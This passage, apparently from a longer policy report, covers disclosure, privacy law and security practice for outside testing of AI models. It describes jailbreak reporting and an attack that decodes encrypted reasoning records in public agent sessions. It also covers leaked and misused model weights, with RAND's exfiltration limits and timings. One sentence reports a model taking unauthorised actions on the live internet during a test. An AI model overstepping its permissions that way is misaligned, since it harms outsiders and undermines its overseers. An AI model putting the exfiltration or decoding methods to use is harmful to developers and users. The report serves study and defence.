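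Models also go out of service quickly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was withdrawn from the chat service before the deadline, which ended the problem for people who used it there. But a newer model trained on many of the same books may have the same flaw, and a report about a retired model doesn't oblige anyone to check the newer one.

Downloadable models are different because their developers can't change the copies already on other people's computers. Nasr's team sent early drafts to the developers of GPT-Neo, Falcon, LLaMA and others. Delaying publication gives these developers time to prepare a statement and perhaps improve the next version.

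The 90-day custom is simplest to follow when a flaw affects only one company's models. The 2023 attack on ChatGPT worked on no other commercial model that the team tried, while the book experiment affected four companies. Testers can't tell in advance how many companies a flaw affects. To learn whom to notify, they must try the attack on more production systems, often without permission and in breach of more terms of service. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter from Disclose.io, likewise describes universal jailbreaks as coordination problems rather than single-vendor bugs.

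### One report for many companies

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a March 2025 paper by Longpre, Appel and their co-authors, proposes a standard report form and a Disclosure Coordination Center, which mainly address this last difficulty. Some of the people who found the ChatGPT flaw co-wrote the paper, according to MIT Media Lab's *Researchers Propose a Better Way to Report Dangerous AI Flaws*. The proposal also includes a checklist for testers and payment by companies for reports of flaws. Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI’s Flaws* adds that outsiders should be able to track whether the developer did anything.

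Majumdar and colleagues describe how the centre could tag each report and let organisations subscribe to the tags that concern them. Meta might follow a tag for one of its Llama models, and a government agency might follow every report about cybersecurity. A report on memorised books could then reach all four companies in Ahmed's experiment, as well as smaller ones that nobody had tested.

A working version appeared in July 2026. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) examined 12 existing reporting systems, consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations and built an open-source reporting tool, which they describe in *FLARE-AI*. It has up to 30 questions, six of them required, and shows only those relevant to the case. In *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) estimate that reporting one flaw to a dozen organisations by hand could take a day or more.

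Sharing reports is particularly risky for memorised data, because the evidence a convincing report needs may be somebody's address. If the tester attaches it, a dozen organisations receive a copy of the leaked data. The report should therefore give counts and a description, and the tester should show the raw text only to the developer that has to confirm the leak. The same caution would apply to secrets found in a model's hidden reasoning. Sharing also creates a security risk, because a centre that collects working attacks is itself a target, and a report that reaches every developer gives each of them a way to attack its rivals' models.

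Google's objection is more basic. It doubts that disclosure programmes are the right answer to jailbreaks, because repairs require "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", and it prefers the feedback buttons in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, reply that developers can block some whole classes of jailbreak after seeing a few examples. They also tried Google's buttons, but found no way to describe a method and received no acknowledgement of their complaint. Google may be right that the underlying weakness takes years to fix, and memorised text is a good example. That justifies allowing more time for the repair, but a company can still acknowledge the report in the meantime.

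Companies have legal reasons to stay away as well. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite scholars who warn that a written record of a risk could help someone suing the developer for negligence. A report about copyrighted books would be especially unwelcome. Secrecy agreements are another obstacle. OpenAI's and Anthropic's bounties for jailbreaks related to weapons of mass destruction require them, and it is unclear whether a participant may warn a second company that has the same flaw.

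HackerOne has endorsed the 2025 proposal, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and AI Security Institute support programmes for disclosing ways around a model's safeguards, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*. Anthropic has opened a programme for reporting jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. Anyone may join without a secrecy agreement, and participants may tell other affected companies and may publish once they have agreed the timing. The programme pays nothing and covers only one kind of flaw, but it is the closest match to the proposal.

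The shared centre has made less progress. When FLARE-AI was released in July 2026, it was a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations. Anthropic and Google had advised on its design, but that does not commit them to act on the reports it sends them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave noted in August that the tool could pass reports to the CERT Coordination Center, but that its success depended on AI companies choosing to take part. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper had used xAI's address for such reports to send it a universal jailbreak that produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and had received only an automated reply.

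## Other people's secrets inside hidden reasoning records

Most of the personal details that came out of ChatGPT had once been on a public web page. Hidden reasoning can contain newer and more dangerous material, such as a password that a programmer gave an AI agent last week. In the summer of 2026, a team led from Tübingen, Germany, decoded the hidden reasoning in thousands of work logs that other people had posted online. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues, 2026) describes what they found and how they handled it.

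### Why customers hold records they cannot read

In a long task, a model needs its earlier hidden reasoning at the next step, but the company that runs the model may not want to store that reasoning, or may have promised not to keep the customer's data. The company therefore encrypts the reasoning and sends the encrypted record to the customer's software, which returns it unread with the next request, as the cryptographer Matthew Green (2026) explains in *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning*. The company then decrypts the record so the model can continue. Encryption also stops competitors from copying the reasoning and lets the company detect tampering.

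A hidden reasoning record looks like a long string of random characters in a log file. Programmers and researchers publish logs of their agents' work, called sessions, so that others can check or continue the work. A careful person first removes names and passwords from the readable text, but cannot check the encrypted records.

Asking an agent to remove secrets from a session can create a new leak. Panfilov and colleagues found that the model often lists the secrets in its hidden reasoning as it identifies what to remove. The user may then publish a session that looks clean but still contains an encrypted copy of everything the agent removed.

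### Real people and invented ones

The team collected 6,708 public sessions from GitHub and Hugging Face and decoded 315,320 reasoning records. About three quarters of the records came from OpenAI's models and the rest from Anthropic's. The team classed only 0.3 per cent of the records as containing genuinely sensitive material, but these came from 328 sessions, or 4.9 per cent of the total.

The paper's summary reports 367 items of personal information and 182 credentials. Some of these don't belong to real people. Many sessions were benchmark runs, in which an agent works through a standard set of tasks, and one benchmark gives the agent an invented person to act for, including a passport and payment card. All nine payment cards in the total came from benchmark sessions. The table adds up the paper's detailed categories, counting each distinct item once.

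| Kind of item | All sessions | Genuine user sessions | Genuine, and only in the hidden reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information | 367 | 204 | 13 |
| Credentials | 182 | 126 | 16 |
| Technical identifiers | 363 | 351 | 30 |
| Other | 29 | 23 | 5 |
| Total | 941 | 704 | 64 |

The genuine credentials were 62 access keys for online services, 33 passwords, 24 access tokens and 7 private keys. The true total may be slightly higher, because people running benchmarks sometimes leave their own keys in the session. The 4.9 per cent figure includes benchmark sessions, and the paper gives no separate share for genuine ones.

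The total of 704 is a poor measure of harm because 279 of those items are file or repository paths. The team's labelling instructions classed file paths as not sensitive, but they also called for accepting a whole group of values if any one of them was real, which may explain why the paths were counted.

The last column shows that about nine in ten of the genuine items also appeared in the readable part of the session, where anyone could have found them without decoding anything. The paper argues that this fraction is not the main concern, because the hidden copies would have survived even if every user had cleaned the visible text. That is a good reason to fix the flaw, but the extra exposure measured was small.

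### How the team handled the data

The paper mentions no advance permission from the model companies or from the people who posted the sessions. It says the team worked in an isolated, secure environment, used AI models to label the decoded text, and securely deleted all the recovered secrets immediately after counting them.

Automated labelling means fewer people read strangers' passwords. But the first labeller was Claude Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic runs on servers it owns or rents. Most of the records came from OpenAI's models, so the labelling apparently passed secrets from OpenAI's customers to a second company. An open model on the team's own computers would have avoided this, though it might have made more labelling mistakes.

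The first labeller flagged 27,165 records, many of them for harmless placeholders. A second pass examined 6,950 of these and kept 1,028. The paper gives no reason for leaving the other 20,215 out of the second pass, so the counts could be too low.

The deletion must also have spared some of the decoded text, and people must have read it, because the paper prints excerpts. These include partly masked examples of leaked keys and of a small business's customer records. The paper also prints long passages from genuine sessions to illustrate the models' reasoning, some of which the team found by searching for the word "cheat". Most of these passages are about programming and probably embarrass nobody, but their owners had not agreed to publication.

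Partial masking has the same weakness here as in the ChatGPT paper, because readers can use the remaining text to find the original. Co-author Luca Beurer-Kellner of the security company Snyk wrote a post about the research, also called *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*. Its illustration hides nearly all of each key and is just as clear without the hidden text, though invented keys would have been safer.

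### A deleted copy and a working key

The OpenAI weights that Carlini's team deleted had never been public. Here, the original sessions were already online. Deleting the researchers' copy of a key does not disable the key, which works until its owner or the issuing service cancels it. Other people or machines may find it before then. *OpenAI Says Its Models Searched GitHub for Leaked API Keys During Training* (Kovacs, 2026) reports OpenAI's disclosure that its own models had used leaked keys.

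Panfilov and colleagues gave their preliminary findings to the model companies, to Hugging Face and to Microsoft, which owns GitHub. They write that this let the companies reduce the immediate risk to users. They do not say whether they or the two platforms warned any key's owner directly. Portugal's new law, by comparison, protects testers only if they also report to whoever is responsible for the personal data involved.

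Immediate deletion can make it harder to warn people, because it may destroy the list of whom to warn. The team could have deleted each secret but kept its type and the location of the session until somebody had told the owner. That would have been manageable for 126 credentials. Warning these owners would also have been easier than contacting the people whose details ChatGPT leaked, because each session was posted from a GitHub or Hugging Face account. The researchers could have asked the two sites to warn the account holders privately, since a public comment under the session would have advertised the leak.

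Nobody knows how many of the 126 credentials still worked. The labellers judged only whether a value had the form of a real key and were told to ignore any sign that it had expired. The paper reports no attempt to use any of the credentials.

The security company Truffle Security scanned every public dataset on Hugging Face for readable secrets. *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of HuggingFace Training Data for Secrets* (Ayrey, 2026) reports 221,303 live credentials in 6,003 datasets. One credential gave access to 393 gigabytes of personal data, covering an estimated 3.7 per cent of the world's population. Confirming that a credential is live presumably requires trying it, which helps identify the urgent leaks but carries the same legal risk as logging in with the shop chatbot's leaked password.

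The Tübingen team's restraint was legally safer, and it need not have left the owners exposed, because a service can check and cancel a key it issued even if nobody can find the customer. Ayrey shared the results with Hugging Face before publication and asks companies that issue keys to help revoke the exposed ones. Going to the issuers seems the best route for a tester who holds many strangers' credentials, provided each issuer receives only its own keys.

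### Consent and European data-protection law

Posting a session in public is not consent to decoding it. The GDPR requires consent to be specific and informed, and the people who posted these sessions did not know what the records contained. They also could not consent for anyone else, including the customers in the small business's records, who may never have used an AI agent or heard of GitHub.

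The GDPR applied to the German institutions on the team because it covers research by any institution established in the EU, wherever the people in the data live. Downloading, decoding and labelling personal data all count as processing it, even if the team deletes it within minutes. The law doesn't protect invented people, but the team could not tell which records described real people until it had decoded them. A password tied to a named person's account is probably personal data, but a company's access key may not be.

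Without consent, the researchers needed another lawful basis, and the paper's ethics discussion doesn't name one. A private institute could argue that it had a legitimate interest in exposing a security flaw, but it would have to show that the processing was necessary and that the interests of the people concerned did not outweigh its own. A public university would more likely rely on its task of carrying out research in the public interest, a task that must have a basis in EU or national law. Either argument is plausible here because the flaw was serious and the results led to a fix.

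The argument for necessity is weaker, because the team had already shown that decoding worked on records it had generated itself, and it had benchmark sessions full of invented personal details. It needed strangers' sessions only to learn how common real leaks were. A random sample of 1,000 sessions would normally have given the share of affected sessions to within about 1.5 percentage points, and the team would have opened only about a seventh as many sessions. The full collection was better for finding rare items such as private keys, but the GDPR's principle of data minimisation requires weighing that improvement against the intrusion.

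The GDPR has no general exemption for research, but it lets researchers reuse data collected for another purpose, and keep it for longer, if they apply safeguards such as minimisation and, where possible, pseudonyms. Countries may also relax some individual rights, including the right to see one's data. The team's quick deletion fits these safeguards well, though the passages it printed from genuine sessions are a weaker fit. Using a hosted labeller adds duties, including a suitable contract with the company that runs it and, if the data leaves Europe, compliance with the transfer rules.

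Article 14 requires anyone who obtains personal data from a source other than the people it concerns to inform those people, normally within a month. An exception, aimed particularly at research, applies where this would be impossible or take disproportionate effort. The researcher must then protect people in other ways, for example by publishing the information they would have been sent. The exception probably covers a bare name with no contact details. It is harder to apply to the 30 genuine email addresses, although the law does not require researchers to keep data just to identify people later.

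Handling some kinds of data, such as health information and political opinions, requires an additional legal ground. The team's list of sensitive items had no category for these kinds of data, so the counts don't show how many such items the team decoded.

A business that posted its customers' details may have to report the breach. Under the GDPR, an organisation must normally tell the regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of a personal data breach, and must also tell the people affected if the risk to them is high. The business is unlikely to be able to do this if the only people who know about the breach have told GitHub's owner, but not the business, and deleted their notes.

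### The notice in May and the repair

Green had already reported the underlying weakness to OpenAI and Anthropic through their bug bounties. Their systems accepted an encrypted record outside the conversation it came from, even from a different customer's account. He published his findings on 29 May 2026.

OpenAI and Anthropic gave Green different answers, though Panfilov and colleagues write only that the providers did not acknowledge any security implications. OpenAI said it could not reproduce the result, and Green sent his test scripts too late. Anthropic saw no security implications but said it might change its documentation to warn developers. Green called that "a fine decision" and took the two replies as permission to publish. He mentions no report to Google, whose models Panfilov's team later tested too.

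The companies' response was easier to defend in May than it looks now. Green had recovered a number he had put into the reasoning himself, but the model mostly did not reveal information he told it to keep secret. He still advised both companies to stop records from working across conversations or accounts, without waiting for someone to find a harmful use.

Within weeks, the Tübingen team had turned the idea into a working attack. It ran its tests in early July, and by 11 August Green had credited the researchers in a note added to his post. The companies therefore probably had much less than the customary 90 days' notice, but all of them acknowledged the report, and the attack stopped working before publication. According to Beurer-Kellner, the companies have largely fixed the flaw by tightening their checks, for example by making a record valid only in the conversation, and for the model,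 that produced it. Green had recommended a similar fix.

The second report contained both a reliable method and a count of real leaks, and the published accounts don't show which persuaded the companies. If the method alone would have been enough, the team could have got the problem fixed without opening strangers' records. But companies that act only on proof that real people are exposed give testers a reason to collect more private data.

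The repair may not protect sessions that people published before it. Panfilov and colleagues argue that the only lasting remedy for old records is to retire the encryption keys that protected them, which would also prevent customers from resuming old work. They do not say whether any company has done this. Beurer-Kellner advises people who shared such sessions to treat any sensitive information in the reasoning as compromised, which in practice means replacing every password and key the agent saw, including those they removed from the visible text.

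## Complete weights and restricted models in outsiders' hands

A developer cannot recall a model's weights once they have leaked, as happened to Meta in 2023. If an outsider only has access to a model on the developer's machines, as happened at Anthropic in 2026, the developer can close the account.

### Meta's LLaMA

On 24 February 2023 Meta offered LLaMA, a family of four language models, to researchers at institutions, government agencies and nongovernmental organisations. Applicants filled in an online form and agreed to a noncommercial licence. CyberScoop reported that Meta approved applicants case by case before giving them the weights. The article *Runaway LLaMA* notes that the models outperformed OpenAI's GPT-3 on all 20 tasks used to compare them.

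About a week later, somebody posted a download link on 4chan, an anonymous message board. According to Tech Newsday's *Meta’s LLaMA leaks*, a user then proposed adding the link to Meta's LLaMA page on GitHub, next to the application form, to "save bandwidth". Futurism's *Loose Lips* concludes that the leaker was most likely someone Meta had given access to. That is a reasonable guess, since Meta had given the files to nobody else, but it still leaves many possible leakers.

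The link used BitTorrent, which lets people who download a file pass pieces of it to each other, so there was no central server for Meta to shut down. Meta sent takedown requests to the websites it could reach. GitHub applied one of them, *Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email* (2023), to a network of 403 linked projects. The notice is dated 20 March, more than two weeks after the leak, and GitHub had no control over the torrent or copies on people's disks. Takedowns probably made the weights harder for casual users to find, but they couldn't recover copies that people had already downloaded.

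*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND, says that at least one, "and arguably" two, of the most capable models of their time have leaked irreversibly. It cites LLaMA and a model from the French company Mistral. The Mistral leak also came from an approved outsider. The company's chief executive said in January 2024 that an employee of an early-access customer was responsible.

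### Claude Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at finding and exploiting software flaws for general release. It limited access to about 40 companies, including Microsoft, Apple and Google, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reports that a handful of other people began using the model the day it was announced. They belonged to a private Discord channel devoted to finding out about unreleased models.

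One member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor and had some access through that job. The group guessed the model's online location from the way Anthropic had named earlier models, which it had learned from a data breach at Mercor, a company that recruits people to give feedback on AI models. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* traces that breach to a compromised open-source tool and presents the incident as a chain in which each breach caused the next. That account gives the Mercor data too much weight, because the location would probably have been useless without the contractor's access.

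The group was able to use the model, but the reports give no sign that it obtained the weights. The Next Web reported that the group gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration. IANS's *Unauthorized Users Have Already Gained Access to Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026) says that the group had also used other Anthropic models. Tom's Hardware reports that members asked Mythos to do simple tasks such as building websites, and avoided cybersecurity so that Anthropic wouldn't notice them.

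Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through "one of our third-party vendor environments" and had found no sign that its own systems were affected, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Investigates Uninvited Access to Mythos AI Model*. The wording suggests the company learned of the problem from journalists. The group still had access when Bloomberg published its story on 21 April.

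None of this was good-faith research, since the users had no permission, weren't looking for flaws to fix, and went to a reporter instead of Anthropic. Under the CFAA, the contractor could argue that the job login already gave access to the model and that there was no gate to bypass. A hard-to-guess address is a poor gate. The other members would have a weaker case if they used a login Anthropic or its contractor issued to someone else.

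David Lindner, the security chief of the software company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak "was bound to happen" because thousands of people at the 40 companies probably had access. He also said, without offering evidence, that China must already have got in. But the leak reportedly happened through a contractor, so giving fewer companies access would not have prevented it. Checking each person's permission for each model probably would have.

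In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations to the programme, each of which had to meet its security requirements first, according to LeoDex's *Anthropic expands Claude Mythos access to 150 orgs ahead of IPO filing*. That condition is sensible, but it applies to customers, and the April access came through a supplier.

Anthropic could end the access by closing accounts, which Meta could not do with LLaMA. But closing an account doesn't undo what people have already done with the model. If the group had used Mythos to find a flaw in a bank's software, it would still have known about the flaw after losing access.

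### The custody problem and RAND's five levels

An account is enough for many tests. But a researcher who studies a model's internal calculations, or retrains it to find out which abilities its safeguards hide, may need the weights. If the developer sends a copy, a thief can attack the tester's defences instead of the developer's. RAND identifies 38 ways of getting at weights, including through additional, less secure copies.

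RAND defines five security levels for protecting model weights against increasingly capable attackers. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs, and mass attacks aimed at nobody in particular | Multifactor login, access logs |
| 2 | Professionals who make a moderate effort or have no particular target | Weights kept only on servers and encrypted, outside security reviews |
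| 3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | No direct reading of the weights, two independent layers of defence |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking groups and intelligence agencies | Hardware limits on outgoing data, four independent layers |
| 5 | The highest-priority operations of the most capable states | Storage on a completely isolated network, eight independent layers |

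Level 2 assumes that the attacker is outside the organisation, and RAND warns that insiders are one of the main risks left at that level. The biggest change in assumptions comes at level 3, where defenders must assume that the attacker already has a valid login or knows of an unreported flaw. An approved researcher who leaks a model, as probably happened with LLaMA, is in effect an insider. At level 4, defenders must expect attackers who know of many unreported flaws, and can no longer rely on software alone for the most important protections.

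RAND based the levels on interviews with about 30 experts, who mostly agreed about levels 1 and 2 but disagreed more about the higher ones. Some wanted to limit access to the weights to the low tens of people, but others thought this unnecessary or impractical. RAND considered level 5 unattainable in 2024. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, published in 2026, is a first attempt to turn level 5 into detailed requirements for data centres.

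Few testing organisations could reach level 3, which requires a security team of at least two dozen people or 5 per cent of staff, whichever is greater. Many testing firms have fewer than two dozen employees. Developers do not always meet the lower levels either. A speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, says that some still keep weights on researchers' laptops, which level 2 rules out.

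The levels cover theft of the weights but not misuse of a model through its normal interface, so a company could reach level 5 and still have an incident like the one with Mythos.

### How long a copy takes

The size of a weights file depends on the number of parameters and the precision, which is the number of bits used to store each one:

file size in bytes = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

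LLaMA's largest model had 65 billion parameters. At 16 bits (2 bytes) each, the file is 130 gigabytes, or 1,040 gigabits. An ordinary office connection of 100 megabits per second would take just under three hours to send it.

A thief can shrink the file by rounding each weight to 4 bits, which lowers the model's quality somewhat but leaves it usable. Programmers were running 4-bit versions of LLaMA on laptops within about two weeks of the leak. RAND therefore advises developers to assume 4 bits per weight when they set transfer limits, and to leave a large margin because part of a model may also be dangerous.

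| Parameters | Precision | File size | Time at 100 megabits per second | Time at 400 kilobytes per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 16 bits | 14 GB | 19 minutes | 4 years |
| 7 billion | 4 bits | 3.5 GB | 5 minutes | 1 year |
| 65 billion | 16 bits | 130 GB | 2.9 hours | 37 years |
| 65 billion | 4 bits | 32.5 GB | 43 minutes | 9 years |
| 1 trillion | 16 bits | 2,000 GB | 44 hours | 570 years |
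| 1 trillion | 4 bits | 500 GB | 11 hours | 143 years |

The last column uses RAND's suggested limit of 400 kilobytes an hour for a server on which approved researchers may run any code they like. (RAND describes this as about 100 bits per second, but it is about 100 bytes per second, eight times as much.) At that rate, a thief could steal a small model in a year, but a very large one would take far too long.

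RAND's other suggestion, which is much looser, is a quota of 1 gigabyte a month for each researcher, with perhaps 50 accounts. One dishonest researcher would need more than 40 years to take the trillion-parameter model at 4 bits per parameter. But someone who controlled all 50 accounts could take it in ten months, whereas RAND's own target is that less than 1 per cent of the weights could be extracted in a year. The total across all accounts therefore needs its own cap.

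### Testing without handing over a copy

The simplest solution to the custody problem is to keep the weights on the developer's machines and have testers work with them there. Testers who study the model's internal calculations can upload code to a server with a strict output limit and receive only the results. For work that needs more freedom, RAND describes an isolated room where researchers may read the weights directly but can't bring in or remove storage devices. Both arrangements are inconvenient. RAND notes that much popular software for debugging and interpretability research requires full access to the weights, so testers might have to rewrite their tools.

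Testers also lose some independence. A developer that can watch every query may learn what the testers are looking for, and can end the work by withdrawing their access. The two sides should therefore agree in the contract what the developer may monitor and when it may withdraw access. The testers can also ask for a cryptographic fingerprint of the weights file, a short code that changes if the file does, to check that the model stays the same throughout the test.

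Access should go to named people. If a team shares one login, the developer can't tell which member used it, or whether the user was on the team. At level 3, RAND suggests that no more than 20 people should be able to copy the weights, and that several people should have to approve each copy. If a developer must send copies out, it can put a different hidden mark in each so that it can trace a leaked file to its recipient. Mistral's chief executive said the leaked copy of its model carried a watermark.

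Encryption protects a copy of the weights in storage or in transit, as long as the key is kept elsewhere. But an ordinary computer has to decrypt the weights to run the model, so an intruder who controls the machine can copy them while it runs. Confidential computing reduces this risk by decrypting data only inside a protected part of the processor. RAND's experts overwhelmingly supported it, although the versions available for AI chips in 2024 did not protect against someone with physical access.

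Logs should record who used the weights, when, and how much data left the system, and nobody should be able to edit them. Someone also needs to review them. The Mythos users apparently went unnoticed by making normal-looking requests, so a monitor that checked only for dangerous requests would have missed them. An alert about an unfamiliar person using a restricted model might have worked better.

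### What a deletion certificate can prove

Deleting a file normally removes only the computer's record of where the file is, and the data stays on the disk until something overwrites it. Backups may hold more copies. A tester who has to delete weights should therefore wipe or destroy every device that held them, or use cryptographic erasure. This requires the tester to store the weights only in encrypted form and then destroy every copy of the key, so that nobody can read any encrypted files that remain.

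A witness can confirm that the tester destroyed a disk or a key, but not that nobody made another copy earlier. The best evidence that nobody did is complete transfer logs from before the deletion and a limit that made a full copy impractical. Without these, a deletion certificate provides only the tester's signed word that no other copy exists.

### Theft exercises without real weights

RAND recommends that companies hire outside red teams to attack their defences, and at level 4 that people try to get weights out of the secure environment. The exercise doesn't have to put the real weights at risk. A team can use one of these instead:

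- **A file of random numbers**, with the same size, format and permissions as the real one. This tests whether anyone notices a very large transfer.
- **The weights of a public model.** The team can run them at the other end to show that the copy arrived intact, and a leak would do no harm.
- **A secret phrase** that the company stores beside the real weights. A tester who can read the phrase has shown that they could reach the weights, and has no need to open them.

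A substitute is useful only if it has the same protection as the original. If the company puts the random file on a less secure server, the exercise tests that server instead of the protection around the real weights. The team should also send any files it takes to one of its own machines that the company has approved, and the written scope should require testers to stop and report if they reach the real weights by accident.

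RAND also suggests placing a fake copy of the weights where no employee has reason to go, and raising an alarm when somebody opens it. Many experts consider such traps ineffective. However, the traps are cheap, and a red team that triggers one shows that the alarm works.

### Trade secrets and copyright

Under American trade-secret law, a tester who holds weights under a confidentiality agreement would probably commit misappropriation by using them for another purpose or passing them on. Deliberate theft can be a federal crime with a maximum of ten years in prison, or 15 if the thief means to benefit a foreign government. Federal law protects a person who discloses a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected crime, but not someone who posts the weights online for the same reason.

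The law is less clear about a stranger who downloads a leaked model. Someone who knows that the weights came from a breach of confidence can be liable, but information stops being a trade secret once it is generally known. The developer could still sue the original leaker. It would also have to show that it had taken reasonable steps to keep the weights secret, which is harder if it has sent them to many researchers.

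Copyright in model weights is doubtful because American law requires a human author. Engineers choose the training data and the method, but an automated process sets the billions of numbers that make up the weights. A developer could argue that the engineers' choices are creative enough to count as authorship. GitHub's response to Meta's notice doesn't settle the question, because websites usually comply with such notices to avoid liability, without deciding whether the copyright exists. A copyright claim over the code supplied with a model is much safer.

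### Export rules

Sending weights to a tester in another country can count as an export. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued a rule that would have required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. (LLaMA's largest model took roughly 5 × 10²³, about a two-hundredth of that.) In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the department said it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind and replace it.

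The announcement left the older restrictions in place, including those on sanctioned countries and on help with weapons programmes. American export law treats showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export. If model weights become controlled again, a team could therefore break the rules without sending them abroad. A team with members from several countries should check for a replacement rule before it accepts a copy of the weights.

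On 16 October 2026, China published its own draft controls, which would add 40 technologies to its export control list, 23 of them related to AI. The draft would ban exports of the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve defence or critical infrastructure, according to *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), a report in the Chinese state media outlet Global Times. Exporters would need a licence for other listed technologies.

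China's draft controls on AI exports cover the deployment of restricted models abroad but not access to them through an API, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). A British tester could therefore keep querying a model in China, but a developer that sent the tester a restricted model's weights might need a licence. Technology that is already public is exempt, so weights that anyone can download should not be affected. The public comment period closed on 15 November. Some transfers have needed advance registration since the day the draft appeared, according to EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026).

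### Official testers

Government testers face the same custody problem, and their duties depend on where they work. Britain's AI Security Institute has no statutory power to demand a model, so it relies on agreements with developers. Its staff have the same duty of confidentiality as other civil servants. Freedom-of-information law lets the government withhold trade secrets, but officials must weigh the public interest in releasing them.

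On 4 August 2026 the institute reported that a later model, Claude Mythos 5, had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) states that the testers had deliberately given the model internet access and that it was running without its cyber safeguards. An official tester with a model in that state has to prevent it from harming outsiders as well as guard it against theft.

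The American testers at NIST's centre need a developer's consent, so the developer can insist that they work on its machines. A federal employee who reveals a company's trade secrets without legal authority commits a crime punishable by up to a year in prison and loss of the job. Outside experts who are not federal employees may be bound only by their contracts.

Under the AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a model without the provider's consent if the documents it has received are not enough to judge whether the provider is complying, or to investigate an EU-wide risk. A provider that refuses access can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act requires officials and the experts they appoint to protect trade secrets and source code. They may ask only for data that is strictly necessary, must keep it secure, and must delete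 it as soon as they no longer need it.

These powers partly conflict with RAND's advice. At level 4, RAND would never allow third parties access to the weights, so a company could not follow that rule exactly and also obey an order to open them to EU evaluators. The Commission can also make a provider stop logging the evaluators' activity, presumably to keep the provider from learning how the tests work, but this would remove the provider's best evidence that no copy of the weights had left. The Commission could keep its own logs, or the two sides could agree on a meter that measures how much data leaves without recording what it contains.

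## Test results that are illegal to possess

No AI company can authorise a test of whether its image model will produce child sexual abuse material (CSAM), because a successful test creates an image that is a crime to make or hold. By contrast, OpenAI could let outsiders extract its own weights, and Anthropic can decide who uses Mythos. Information about nuclear weapons raises a related problem, since the government can restrict it even if a private company's model produced it.

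### American law on CSAM

Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe CSAM as the only media that is illegal in the United States to create, possess or distribute. Several of them work at Thorn, a nonprofit that builds technology to protect children from sexual abuse. They set out who may do what under American law:

| | Hold the material | Use lists of known files | Train models on it | Generate it |
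|---|---|---|---|---|
| General public | No | No | No | No |
| AI developers | Generally no | Yes | Generally no | No |
| Reporting hotlines | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Law enforcement | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Only law enforcement can legally prompt a model for child sexual abuse images to test whether it will produce them, and Kale and colleagues note that law enforcement may lack the money or expertise to do so. A private red team has no general research defence. The prompting itself is illegal, so a tester who deletes the output has still broken the law.

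Federal law has a narrow defence for someone who possesses fewer than three child sexual abuse images and promptly destroys them or reports them to the police. It helps a person who comes across an image by accident, but it doesn't cover making one, and a systematic test could soon produce more than two.

In 2002 the Supreme Court struck down a ban on wholly virtual child sexual abuse images on First Amendment grounds, partly because no child had been harmed in making them, though the government can still prosecute obscene ones. Pfefferkorn (2024), in *New Paper on AI-Generated CSAM*, concludes that the First Amendment protects some AI-generated material but not, for example, faked pornographic images of real girls. Testers can't safely rely on this distinction because they don't know in advance what a model will produce or whether a face in the output belongs to a real child from the training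 data.

### Reporting and keeping the evidence

Online service providers that learn of apparent CSAM on their systems must report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which runs the American hotline. *How red teaming can help reduce child safety risks in generative AI* (2026), a paper from the industry group Tech Coalition, says companies must also report illegal material they find during red teaming or model training. A university laboratory or a small testing firm may not count as a provider, but it can still report what it finds.

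The provider must preserve the material for a year after reporting it. Congress extended the period in 2024 because investigators had struggled to pursue cases before the evidence disappeared (Mithani, 2025, *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*). Deleting the material immediately, which was good practice with OpenAI's weights, could therefore be an offence.

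The preservation rule gives outside testers no right to build a private archive. Sending the developer a screenshot of an illegal image, the usual way to prove a flaw, could count as distribution. A contractor who unexpectedly gets such an image on a client's system should normally stop, make no copy, and tell the client's legal team where it is. The contract should name a contact on that team before testing starts.

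Reports from tests also add to a heavy workload. Pfefferkorn warned in 2024 that platforms would report all AI-generated material, legal or not, to a system already receiving more than 30 million reports a year. The Tech Coalition has since produced a standard template that companies can use to tell NCMEC that an image came from a test and that there is no typical suspect or victim. This should help investigators set these reports aside sooner, but using the template doesn't give the company immunity for having made the image.

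### What the legal risk does to testing

Riana Pfefferkorn, a lawyer at Stanford, and her colleagues studied the effect of these laws in a 2025 report on AI-generated CSAM. They conducted 52 interviews between June 2024 and May 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *Student Misuse of AI-Powered Undress Apps*. They spoke to people in schools, technology companies, law enforcement and other groups, and found that legal risk was hindering red teaming at the companies that build mainstream models.

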